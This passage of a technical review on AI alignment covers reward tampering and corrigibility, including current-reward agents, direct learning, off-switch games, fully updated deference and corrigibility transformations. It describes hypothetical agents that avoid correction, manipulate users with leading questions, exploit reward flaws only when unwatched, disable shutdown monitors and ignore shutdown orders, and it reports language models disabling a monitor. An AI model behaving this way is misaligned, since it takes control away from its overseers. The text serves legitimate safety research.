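Future reward functions can still matter indirectly, because they determine what the agent will do later. An agent that now values rocks might spend ten steps pushing them into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and spend the next ten steps pushing them out again. Current-reward agents can treat a possible future change like this in two ways, which lead to opposite behaviour.

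A current-reward agent of the first kind takes it into account. It predicts that it will choose A₂ to suit R₂, and it judges the result by R₁. This creates the path

A₁ → R₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₁(S₃)

The path passes through a later action of the same machine, but that action serves a different reward function, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw the agent at each time step as a separate agent. An earlier agent can make a later one pursue the earlier agent's goal by keeping the reward function as it is. In the grid, this agent collects rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter squares. It never tampers to make its task easier, but it does tamper by avoiding correction, which preserves the designer's mistake. For the same reason, the delivery robot took a detour to avoid meeting its user.

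An agent of the second kind plans as if it would keep choosing all its actions by R₁ even if its reward function changes, so no path leads from R₂ to its objective. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor goes to the parameter squares. It takes the shortest way to the rocks, which crosses the user's square directly below its starting square. Crossing that square changes its parameters, and it collects diamonds instead.

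An example with invented numbers illustrates how the three agents choose. Suppose an object counts for ten steps if the agent crosses the user's square, eight if it walks around the user, and six if it does so and then changes d to 1. Suppose also that the agent delivers one of each kind of object that its reward function favours at that point.

| Plan | What the agent would deliver | Standard agent's forecast | First kind of current-reward agent | Second kind |
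|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the user's square | a diamond | 10 | −10 | **10** |
| Walk around the user | a rock | 8 | **8** | 8 |
| Walk around, then change d | both | **12** | 0 | 6 |

The standard agent expects each plan to score well under whatever reward function that plan leads to, and it tampers. The other two agents use the original function throughout, so delivering a diamond lowers their score. One predicts that after meeting the user it would deliver a diamond, which it scores at −1 per step. The other wrongly predicts that it would deliver a rock in every case, so it takes the quickest route.

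The second kind of agent has as much influence over its reward function as the standard agent. Its choice of route still determines whether it ends up valuing rocks or diamonds, and it could still step on the parameter squares. By the definitions of Armstrong and colleagues, its reward function remains influenceable. The design removes only the agent's motive to use that influence. The diagram that proves the motive is gone describes the future the agent plans for, in which R₂ does not affect its later actions, although in the real world it still does.

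An indifferent agent neither resists correction nor seeks it. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would collect rocks and never go there. If a parameter square lay on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it and change its goal by accident. An agent of the first kind would guard against such accidents, so the choice between the two kinds depends on whether the designer worries more about losing a good reward function or being stuck with a bad one.

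Earlier work was mostly about the risk that an agent would lose a good reward function. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges changes to itself by its present utility function and makes only those that are strict improvements. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved the stronger result that every optimal policy of an agent of the first kind leaves its goals essentially unchanged. They describe a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. A standard agent would use the bug, and after that it would only need to prevent anyone from undoing the change. An agent of the second kind would see neither benefit nor harm in using the bug, because it would expect to go on playing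 chess as well as before.

The 2016 paper concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent both uses its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour. It therefore counts the second kind of agent, which lacks this foresight, as faulty. In 2021, the same lack of foresight was treated as an advantage in a setting where a user might need to correct the agent.

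### Three assumptions

These results depend on arrows that the diagrams leave out, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

For both kinds of current-reward agent, the implemented reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if anyone else can read the function. For example, other people or programs might cooperate more readily with an agent that is rewarded for cooperating, which would give the agent a reason to adopt such a reward function to gain their cooperation.

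The reward functions must also be uninformative about how the state of the world will change. Otherwise an agent of the first kind might change its reward function in case the user's reaction reveals something useful. This assumption is unnecessary for an agent of the second kind if it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, a reward function must be state-based, meaning that the score it gives a future moment may depend on the state of the world at that moment but not on which reward function the agent has then. A function that gave a bonus for still being in force would break this rule. The agent would value keeping that function for its own sake, even if it planned as if the function would stay in control. This assumption, too, is necessary for both kinds of agent.

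Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that many real situations will not fully meet these conditions, and recommend judging how closely each case meets them. Privacy seems the hardest condition to meet for a widely used system, because people study such systems closely and change their behaviour in response.

### Which learning algorithms plan around interference?

A common learning algorithm can, without special effort, produce something close to an agent of the second kind, even though such an agent has to plan on a false premise. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for instance because a supervisor steps in. Replacing an agent's actions differs from changing its reward function, but both raise the question of whether the agent plans around the interference.

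The answer depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, the method that Armstrong and colleagues used for the parents gridworld, adjusts its estimate towards

r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. It uses the best action even if a supervisor would prevent the agent from taking it. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows, so its estimates include the effects of future interference. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning, if it tries every action in every state often enough, converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered.

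They tested this in two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which its moves become partly random. Q-learning left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores interference with its actions is safe to correct, but it also fails to protect itself from interference like the whisky's.

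A third experiment shows the value of the blindness. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

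In all 100 training runs, Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and kept getting caught. An evolutionary method, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that score best, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward function is wrong.

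Q-learning did plan around its parents' answers in the parents gridworld, because the designer had made the agent's belief about its reward function part of the state, and Q-learning takes full account of how its actions change the state. Langlois and Everitt similarly point out that Q-learning would learn to stay sober in the whisky example if the designer recorded drunkenness as a change in the world instead of a change to the agent's actions. A designer who relies on Q-learning for indifference to correction therefore also has to keep the correction out of the agent's model of the world.

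### Removing the motive without a false premise

That requirement becomes harder to meet as agents learn more about their own situation. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) proposes a design that works even if the agent knows that it can be corrected and what would happen if it were. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes that people request through designated channels. The transformation makes almost any goal corrigible in three steps.

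First, the agent gets the option to refuse any request without penalty. Along with each ordinary action, it chooses whether to accept or refuse a request that arrives during that action. In an earlier blog post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. An agent that can refuse has no reason to spend effort preventing people from asking.

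Second, the agent's reward for an action becomes the total reward it could expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused all requests. It receives this amount immediately, whether it actually refuses or not, and it cares about nothing later. Third, it receives a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept. If Q(a, refuse) is the expected total under the original goal, the new rewards are:

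- for taking action a and refusing requests: Q(a, refuse)
- for taking action a and accepting requests: Q(a, refuse) + δ

In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down, but it can first detour to a button that prevents such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, and a request arrives half the time.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
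|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Push the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Push the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

An agent with the original goal goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer took away its ability to refuse, it would push the button, because 9 is more than 5. After the transformation, its best choice is to go straight to the target and accept shutdown. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

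Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible. The proof also shows that, until a request arrives, an agent can follow the new goal and still achieve the original goal as well as an agent that pursues the original goal directly. The conditions resemble those for current-reward agents. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, which is close to the state-based assumption. The performance claim also requires the world to respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal, which is close to privacy.

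Two gridworld experiments compared the transformation with standard training. In the first, two squares on the way to the goal each had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down, and a separate button could disable each one. Only one square was a designated channel, and the agent was supposed to accept shutdown from it and disable the other. With the designated square active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, depending on whether the other square was also active at the start. These rates are about the same as the square's 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. No other design reached 10%, including one that gave a large reward for shutting down.

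In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received a request to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted a change in 95% to 98% of test episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for agents with standard training. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per episode, while the standard agents picked 7.82. The agents that couldn't refuse also ended up with fewer pieces of ripe fruit, so forcing them to accept changes had given them a reason to stay away from the supervisor.

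Hudson also tried the idea on language models by describing a transformed goal in the prompt for a coding task. The models could disable a monitor that would shut them down for cheating. They often disabled it when given the original goal, but almost never did with the transformed goal. This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds, because the transformed-goal prompt explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor. The experiment shows that they followed the instruction, but not whether training on transformed rewards would have the same effect.

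Under the transformation, an agent has no reason to give up reward to block a designated channel, but it also has no reason to leave the channel alone if blocking it loses it nothing, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to interference. The agent can also block a channel as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. It still has a motive to resist changes made outside the designated channels. Hudson considers this desirable, but it means that someone has to choose those channels well in advance.

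In the blog post, Hudson names two theoretical weaknesses. The argument assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, choosing actions for what they cause, and nobody has a reliable way to train an agent to do this. An extension of the method also penalises the agent for building other agents that resist correction, but it lacks a strict definition of what counts as building an agent. One commenter objected that trained systems may not pursue their reward at all. Hudson replied that the transformed rewards would reinforce accepting changes at every step, whatever the system ends up pursuing.

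Like the second kind of current-reward agent, a transformed agent will accept a correction but has no reason to seek one unless its original goal provides that reason. It will collect rocks with full skill until somebody notices. An agent would have a reason to ask if it treated the intended reward function as an unknown fact and tried to maximise that function.

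## Can the reward function be a fact that the agent can only discover?

Everitt and colleagues describe a design of this kind, called direct learning, which has no implemented reward function. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, R_*, which it can't observe. It treats data from the user, such as answers, corrections or demonstrations, as evidence about R_*.

In the causal influence diagram for this design, nothing has an arrow into R_*. R_* has arrows into every reward and into each piece of data, D_t. The preceding state and action also have arrows into the data, because what a user says depends on the situation and on what the agent has just asked. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

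E[R_*(S_{t+1}) + R_*(S_{t+2}) + … | the data so far, π]

R_* is one of the facts that make up the environment, and η gives probability 1 to the reward function that R_* equals in that environment. This learning process is uninfluenceable because no path leads from the agent's actions to R_*.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's square as soon as it can, learns that diamonds are the goal, and collects them. If the grid also contained a source that the learner had reason to distrust, the learner would not update its beliefs on information from that source.

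The best-known case of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In this two-player game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot learns about it from what the person does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is unaware of the robot. In the cooperative game, the person knows that the robot is learning and can choose actions that teach it.

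### Leading questions

One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical robots found paper clips easier to make than pencils and asked its supervisor a leading question. An example with invented numbers shows why a direct learner would gain nothing from doing this. Suppose a batch of paper clips is worth 10 if the user wants paper clips, a batch of pencils is worth 6 if the user wants pencils, and the wrong product is worth 0. The robot can make one batch, and it initially believes the user is equally likely to want either product.

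The robot can ask a neutral question, which users answer truthfully with probability 0.9. Or it can ask a leading question. Users who want paper clips then always say "paper clips", but so do 80% of the users who want pencils. The leading question gets the answer "paper clips" with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. By Bayes' rule, that answer raises the probability that the user wants paper clips only to

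½ / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

The other answer, "pencils", has probability 0.1 and lowers the robot's belief to 0. The robot's expected belief after asking is therefore 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.5, the same as before it asked. The robot learns less from an answer that it has made more predictable. Conservation of expected evidence applies to every action because no path leads from the agent's actions to R_*, so a Bayesian agent can plan to learn more but can't plan to move its belief in a chosen direction.

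Many systems instead learn the reward function with a separate component, which Everitt and Hutter call a reward predictor. Suppose this component naively treats every question as neutral, while the robot's planner correctly predicts how people will respond to each question. After the answer "paper clips", the predictor assigns paper clips a probability of 0.9, no matter how the robot obtained the answer.

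| Question | Expected belief in paper clips: direct learner | Expected belief in paper clips: naive predictor | Expected reward: direct learner | Expected reward: naive predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | **7.2** | 7.2 |
| Leading | 0.5 | 0.82 | 5.6 | **8.64** |

The direct learner asks the neutral question because the answer helps it make the right product, while the robot with the naive predictor asks the leading question. That robot expects a reward of 8.64, since nine times out of ten its predictor will assign 90% probability to paper clips, but the user can expect only 5.6.

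Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this contrast. For the naive case, they use a predictor that works like a lookup table and an environment where the true reward is always below ½. A policy that keeps writing the maximum reward of 1 into the table for whatever has just happened is then worth more than twice as much to the agent as any honest policy. The direct learner is indifferent between two policies that produce different data but give actions and observations the same probabilities, whatever the true reward function is. Everitt and Hutter admit this comparison is somewhat contrived, because an agent with better data would normally use it to choose better actions. In practice, the direct learner will therefore usually prefer the honest policy.

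The drawback they see is practical. Engineers like to build systems from separate components, and full Bayesian reasoning is often too expensive to compute.

### What the agent still wants from its user

A direct learner can't change R_*, but it can affect the data. Everitt and colleagues work out why it might want to, under three assumptions adapted from those for current-reward agents:

- The data are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions.
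- R_* has no effect on how the state of the world changes, so the data can't help the agent to predict those changes.
- The rewards do not depend on the data.

If the data are private and the rewards don't depend on them, every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to get better information, as when the robot wipes its camera lens. If R_* also has no effect on the state, the data are informative only about R_*. A direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

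Real users don't always fit these assumptions. Someone who wants diamonds may dig for some, so R_* does affect the state of the world. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's actions are the data and can also change the world directly. A robot might then try to influence those actions for a practical reason, such as getting help with a heavy rock.

Even when the assumptions hold, an agent that wants better information can do harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose the robot in the factory could badger users until 99% of them answered truthfully. Its expected reward would rise from 7.2 to 7.92, so it would give up as much as 0.72 to do this. The robot would weigh the user's distress against this gain only if the reward functions it considers possible include that distress. If all of them subtracted 1 for badgering,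 the robot would ask politely. The designer must therefore make sure the robot knows a good deal about how to treat people before it asks them what they want.

### Specifying how people answer

The direct learner needs to know how the data depend on R_*. This link is called the likelihood function:

P(D_{t+1} | R_*, S_t, A_t)

The robot in the factory can learn from experience how often users say "paper clips" after a particular question. But it can't learn how often users who want pencils say "pencils", because it never observes what anyone wants. If nine users in ten say "paper clips", perhaps nine in ten want paper clips and everyone is truthful, or perhaps only half want them and the question is leading. The robot sees the same answers either way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer must specify the likelihood, and that the agent's inferences are highly sensitive to both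 the likelihood and the prior. The customer who keeps praising the mobster's hot pot presents the same problem, which in this model lies in the likelihood.

A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational. If Q(o; R) is the total reward that a person can expect under R after choosing the option o, the model takes

P(o | R) ∝ exp(Q(o; R) / β)

The person almost always chooses the best option when β is close to 0 and chooses at random when β is very large. In between, the person is more likely to choose better options. For example, if a truthful answer is worth 2.2β more than a false one, the person gives it nine times as often, which matches the 90% for the neutral question.

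This formula describes a person who is trying to get what they want, so it does not apply to data that the agent has tampered with. If the AI that runs a city fills in the residents' web form itself, a likelihood that treats the entries as the residents' choices will be wrong. To handle such cases, the designer would have to specify what the data look like after every kind of tampering, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

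A direct learner with the wrong likelihood can't plan to mislead itself, because it uses the same wrong model to predict what it will hear, but it can do so by accident. If the robot believes that the leading question is neutral, it values both questions at 7.2 and will ask whichever is quicker. If that is the leading one, the user can expect 5.6, as with the naive predictor. The robot with the naive predictor, however, would ask the leading question even if it took somewhat longer.

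Everitt and Hutter also warn that an agent that doesn't want to corrupt its data may still come to prefer situations that corrupted data make look good. If the data consist only of a reward signal, the agent can't distinguish a good state from one in which the sensor is stuck on high. They recommend decoupled data, which give the agent information about situations other than its current one, so that it can check one source against another. A person's actions in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are partly decoupled, because they show which future the person is aiming for. But Everitt and Hutter cite a constructed environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent the corruption.

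### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

If the designer might get the likelihood wrong, people need to be able to correct the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that many standard designs for rational agents create strong incentives for self-preservation, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve its objective. It also argues that designs are safer when the agent is uncertain about its objective. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), this is because the agent interprets a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off has the higher reward.

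Suppose that a robot's plan is worth 10 to its user with probability p, and −10 otherwise. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or wait while the user decides whether to let it continue. Suppose also that the user makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected rewards are

- acting at once: 10 × (2p − 1)
- waiting for the user: 10 × (p − e)

With p = 0.6 and a user who never errs, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. More generally, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good will wait as long as e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Under this condition, the robot defers without being programmed to obey.

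Milli and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes disobey. For example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident. In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow the order. The reward function is a weighted sum of features of each action. The person knows this function but may give a bad order by mistake. The robot knows the features and learns the weights from the orders.

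They prove that if a robot has a correct model and always takes the action with the highest expected reward given the orders so far, it does at least as well on average as a robot that follows every order. The ordered action is one of the robot's options, so the robot departs from the order only when it expects another action to do better. They also prove that this robot will follow every order if and only if the person always gives the best order. When people make more mistakes, the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more from using its own judgement.

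The guarantee fails if the robot's model is missing something people care about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err towards obedience until their models are better.

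In one of their examples, there are two features and three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. The middle action is never strictly the best, whatever weights the person has, so a robot with this model will never see a reason to follow an order to take it. If the middle action is switching off, the robot won't be convinced to do it however many times the person orders it to.

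### When there is nothing left to learn

As the robot learns, its chance of being wrong falls. Once it is lower than the user's, the robot stops waiting for permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If we know something about an AI's true objective that the AI doesn't, it has a reason to let us switch it off. But an AI that wants to achieve that objective does even better by finding out what we know and then carrying on. Once it has learned everything it can from us, it has no further reason to defer.

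Milli and colleagues prove almost the same result but consider it desirable. In their model, if the robot's estimate of the weights converges to the truth, the robot ends up obeying orders only when they are the best available, and ignoring the others serves the user. The two sides agree on how the robot will behave but consider different outcomes of its learning. Its refusal to stop does no harm if it has learned what people want, but prevents people from correcting the error if it has become certain of something false.

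Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the second case with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, and it will ask them. Shouting at it to stop making paper clips doesn't change its goal, because it isn't uncertain about whether to make them. Uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction only on matters that its prior leaves open, and only until the agent has resolved that uncertainty.

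An agent can also be impossible to correct from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), where CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, adapts Milli and colleagues' model to include programming errors. The reward depends on an unknown number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot does not consider that its formula might be wrong.

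A robot with the sign error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It does real damage only if θ is also 1, which happens in 5% of cases. But those cases subtract 2.5 from the average, and the person can never gain more than 2 in the others, so the game's expected value is negative however well the person plays.

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage. The faulty robot ignores the order. It treats the order as evidence about θ, but by its formula it should carry on whichever value θ has. If a programmer forces the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the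 person could stop it, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

Carey chose these numbers so that a rare error would outweigh everything else, and the game doesn't show how common such errors are. It does show that the optimistic theorems depend on the assumption that the robot has the correct beliefs given its evidence. An off switch matters most when that assumption is false.

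Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot check its own model by obeying every order for a while and testing how well the model explains the orders. If the model does badly, the robot should go on obeying. Carey gives a case that this check misses. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The person always orders the good one, but the robot records each order as a request for the combined action, which its model predicts perfectly. After the trial period, the robot trusts its model, decides to take the combined action, and does the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every future order to shut down.

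Carey instead prefers a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

### Letting people change the learning process

Instead of switching the agent off, people might want to repair its prior or its likelihood. This conflicts with the idea of an uninfluenceable reward function. Armstrong and colleagues recognised the conflict and warned that a learning process that allows such repairs is almost certainly riggable. They don't prove this, but a small extension of the factory example shows why it is plausible.

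Suppose an engineer can replace the robot's learning process with the rule "the user wants paper clips". The engineer does this with probability 0.1 if the robot works quietly, and with probability 0.3 if it keeps reporting faults in the pencil machine. Otherwise, the robot asks its neutral question as before. The expected probability of the paper clip reward function is then

- working quietly: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55
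- complaining: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

The whole process, including the engineer, is riggable. If the robot maximises whichever function it ends up with, its expected reward is 10 with the change and 7.2 without it, so complaining raises its overall expected reward from 7.48 to 8.04.

The process would be unriggable if the robot had no effect on the engineer, or if the engineer's changes left the expected reward function the same. Neither is likely, because people change a system in response to what it does, and usually to change its goal.

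The designer could instead treat the engineer's change as more data about R_*. Learning would then be uninfluenceable again, but the change would affect the robot only as much as the robot's likelihood function allows. A robot with a bad model of engineers might give the change almost no weight, and Carey's faulty robot would carry on regardless. The designer therefore has to choose between a correction that takes effect whatever the agent believes, which gives the agent something to manipulate, and one that the agent weighs as evidence, which may fail when people need it most.

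Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers of uninfluenceable processes must rigorously define a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

Everitt and colleagues propose to keep the corrections binding but remove the agent's motive to manipulate them. Their agent learns about the reward function as a direct learner does, but plans as if its present learning process will never change. This applies the idea behind the second kind of current-reward agent to the learning process instead of the reward function. In the factory, the robot would judge both working quietly and complaining by its present process and value them at 7.2 each, so it would have no reason to encourage or obstruct the engineer. If the learning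 caused trouble, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which would make the robot an ordinary current-reward agent.

The process is still riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because complaining makes the change more likely. The robot also has no reason to point out mistakes in its likelihood or to protect a good learning process from damage.

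Carey's paper warns about this general sort of indifference. In one version of the game, a robot that shuts down receives as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on. If avoiding the off switch would reduce its reward even slightly, the robot leaves the switch alone and the person can stop it. But if avoiding the switch would increase its reward even slightly, for instance because it can reuse the switch's parts, the robot avoids the switch and the person can no longer stop it.

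### Making deference an objective of its own

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) gives further reasons not to rely on uncertainty alone. It extends the off-switch game to two robots, each of which can choose one of two actions or ask for human supervision, and calculates what the robots would do for different beliefs about what the person wants and how often the person decides rationally. Both robots accept supervision only for some combinations of these beliefs, so a designer would have to choose the robots' beliefs to suit the particular supervisor. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational.

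In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) reports a similarly surprising result from Garber and colleagues' work on an off-switch game where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. Giving the person more information can make the machine less willing to wait, because the machine's decision to wait also gives the person information.

Nayebi's solution is to reward deference directly. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In the simplest version, the deference term is +1 if the agent waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. If the task term always lies between −B and B, and the weights are α₁ to α₅ in the order given, one of the conditions is

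α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

The agent gains 2α₁ from the deference term by waiting. This is more than it could lose from truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits even if it is fully updated and certain that the person is about to make a mistake.

Nayebi's approach gives up the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, since a careless person may approve a bad plan. To guarantee that people benefit, Nayebi must assume that the person always switches the agent off when its plan is expected to be worse than doing nothing, and that switching it off does no harm on average. Designers also have to specify or train the safety terms, and Nayebi's guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors in them.

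Hudson's corrigibility transformation (2026) is a milder version of the same idea, which gives the agent a small bonus for accepting requests. If a designer applied it to a direct learner, the agent would still have a reason to ask users what they want, because better information would raise its expected reward under the original goal. The bonus would lead it to accept a correction even if it were sure the correction was wrong. A bad likelihood could still lead the agent to the wrong goal, but would not give it a reason to refuse correction through a designated channel.

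## Can the agent be given the reward function it would have learned under another policy?

A direct learner's designer has to specify how people's answers depend on what they want. Another design keeps an ordinary learning process but applies it to what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with three instructions about an envelope:

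- Maximise the reward function that somebody put in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched you on.

If the envelope's past contents determine the reward function, the agent can learn what they are but can't change them. If its future contents determine it, the process is riggable, because the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If the reward function is instead what people would have written without the agent's message, the agent can still put that message in the envelope, but it gains nothing, because the message isn't evidence of what they would have written.

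Everitt and Hutter point out two similar suggestions from 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed putting an AI's goal in a hidden envelope that it can't reach, so that it has to work out what is inside. Paul Christiano proposed agents that do whatever a person would approve of after thinking about it for a long time, even though nobody does the thinking.

### From a default policy to a reward function

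Armstrong and colleagues turn the last instruction into a general construction. The designer picks a default policy π, which stays fixed whatever the agent itself does, and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

where h runs over the complete histories. For each environment, we work out which histories the default policy would produce there, apply the original learning process ρ to each one, and average the results. The agent then uses the bridge formula as before:

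P(R | h_n, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The agent uses its real history, h_n, only to work out which environment it is in. The histories that go into ρ are hypothetical. Since η_π depends only on the environment, the new process ρ_π is uninfluenceable, whatever ρ and the prior were.

In the career example, the construction gives R_B these probabilities under three default policies:

| Environment | Default: ask the mother | Default: ask the father | Default: pick a parent at random |
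|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| μ_BD | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| μ_DB | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| μ_DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the default is "ask the mother", Ben becomes certain of R_B when his mother says "banker", but still gives it probability ½ whatever his father says. This is the earlier rule in which only the mother's opinion counts. If the default is to ask a parent chosen at random, Ben gets his other uninfluenceable rule, in which the two careers are equally likely to be right when the parents disagree.

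The child who knows that the environment is μ_BD is now certain of R_B from the start. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, the child asks the father and scores 10, instead of asking the mother and scoring 9, as before. Armstrong and colleagues compared an agent that works this way with the standard one in the parents gridworld.

The construction also removes the agent's motive for the chess swap, which the arithmetic correction did not. Suppose the default is to do nothing before the toss, and the agent's choice doesn't affect how the coin lands. Then the reward function is R_W in the environment where the coin lands heads and 1 − R_W in the other. An agent that swaps still has R_W when it plays white, so it still has to win. The construction also never produces negative weights, because it only averages probabilities that ρ already gives. But if the designer had chosen "swap" as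 the default, the agent would always try to lose.

In an earlier blog post, *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong applied a version of the idea to a similar trick. An AI will maximise either u or v, depending on which is written on a piece of paper in an hour. It buys a lottery ticket and plans to write u if the ticket wins and v if it loses, so that its goal is u when it has the money to pursue u. If the AI instead evaluates its plans by whichever function would have been on the paper had it done nothing, the ticket doesn't affect its goal and it gains nothing from the plan.

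### Two copies of the world

A twin network is a causal graph with one copy of the world for what happens and another for what would have happened. The computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced it in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes building one by duplicating every observable node in a causal graph and giving both copies of a node the same hidden causes. The two copies of the world follow the same rules, and only the hidden causes connect them. A researcher can answer a counterfactual question by entering what happened in one copy, making the hypothetical change in the other, and calculating the probabilities.

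In the career example, the environment μ is the shared hidden cause:

- In the real copy, μ and the child's own policy determine the real history.
- In the hypothetical copy, μ and the default policy determine a hypothetical history, and ρ then gives the reward function.
- The reward is the score that the hypothetical copy's reward function gives to the real history.

Everitt and colleagues draw a twin network for an agent whose implemented reward function changes over time. Its reward at time t is

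r_t = R̃_t(S_t)

where S_t is the real state of the world and R̃_t is the reward function that the agent would have had by then under the default policy. No path leads from the agent's actions to R̃_t. The real reward function, R_t, can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. Under the three assumptions they made for current-reward agents, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for R_t is therefore to make it more informative about R̃_t.

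This gives the agent with the envelope a reason to leave the writer alone for the hour, since the less it interferes, the more it can learn about the hypothetical message from the real one. But like a direct learner, it might also get information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the writer.

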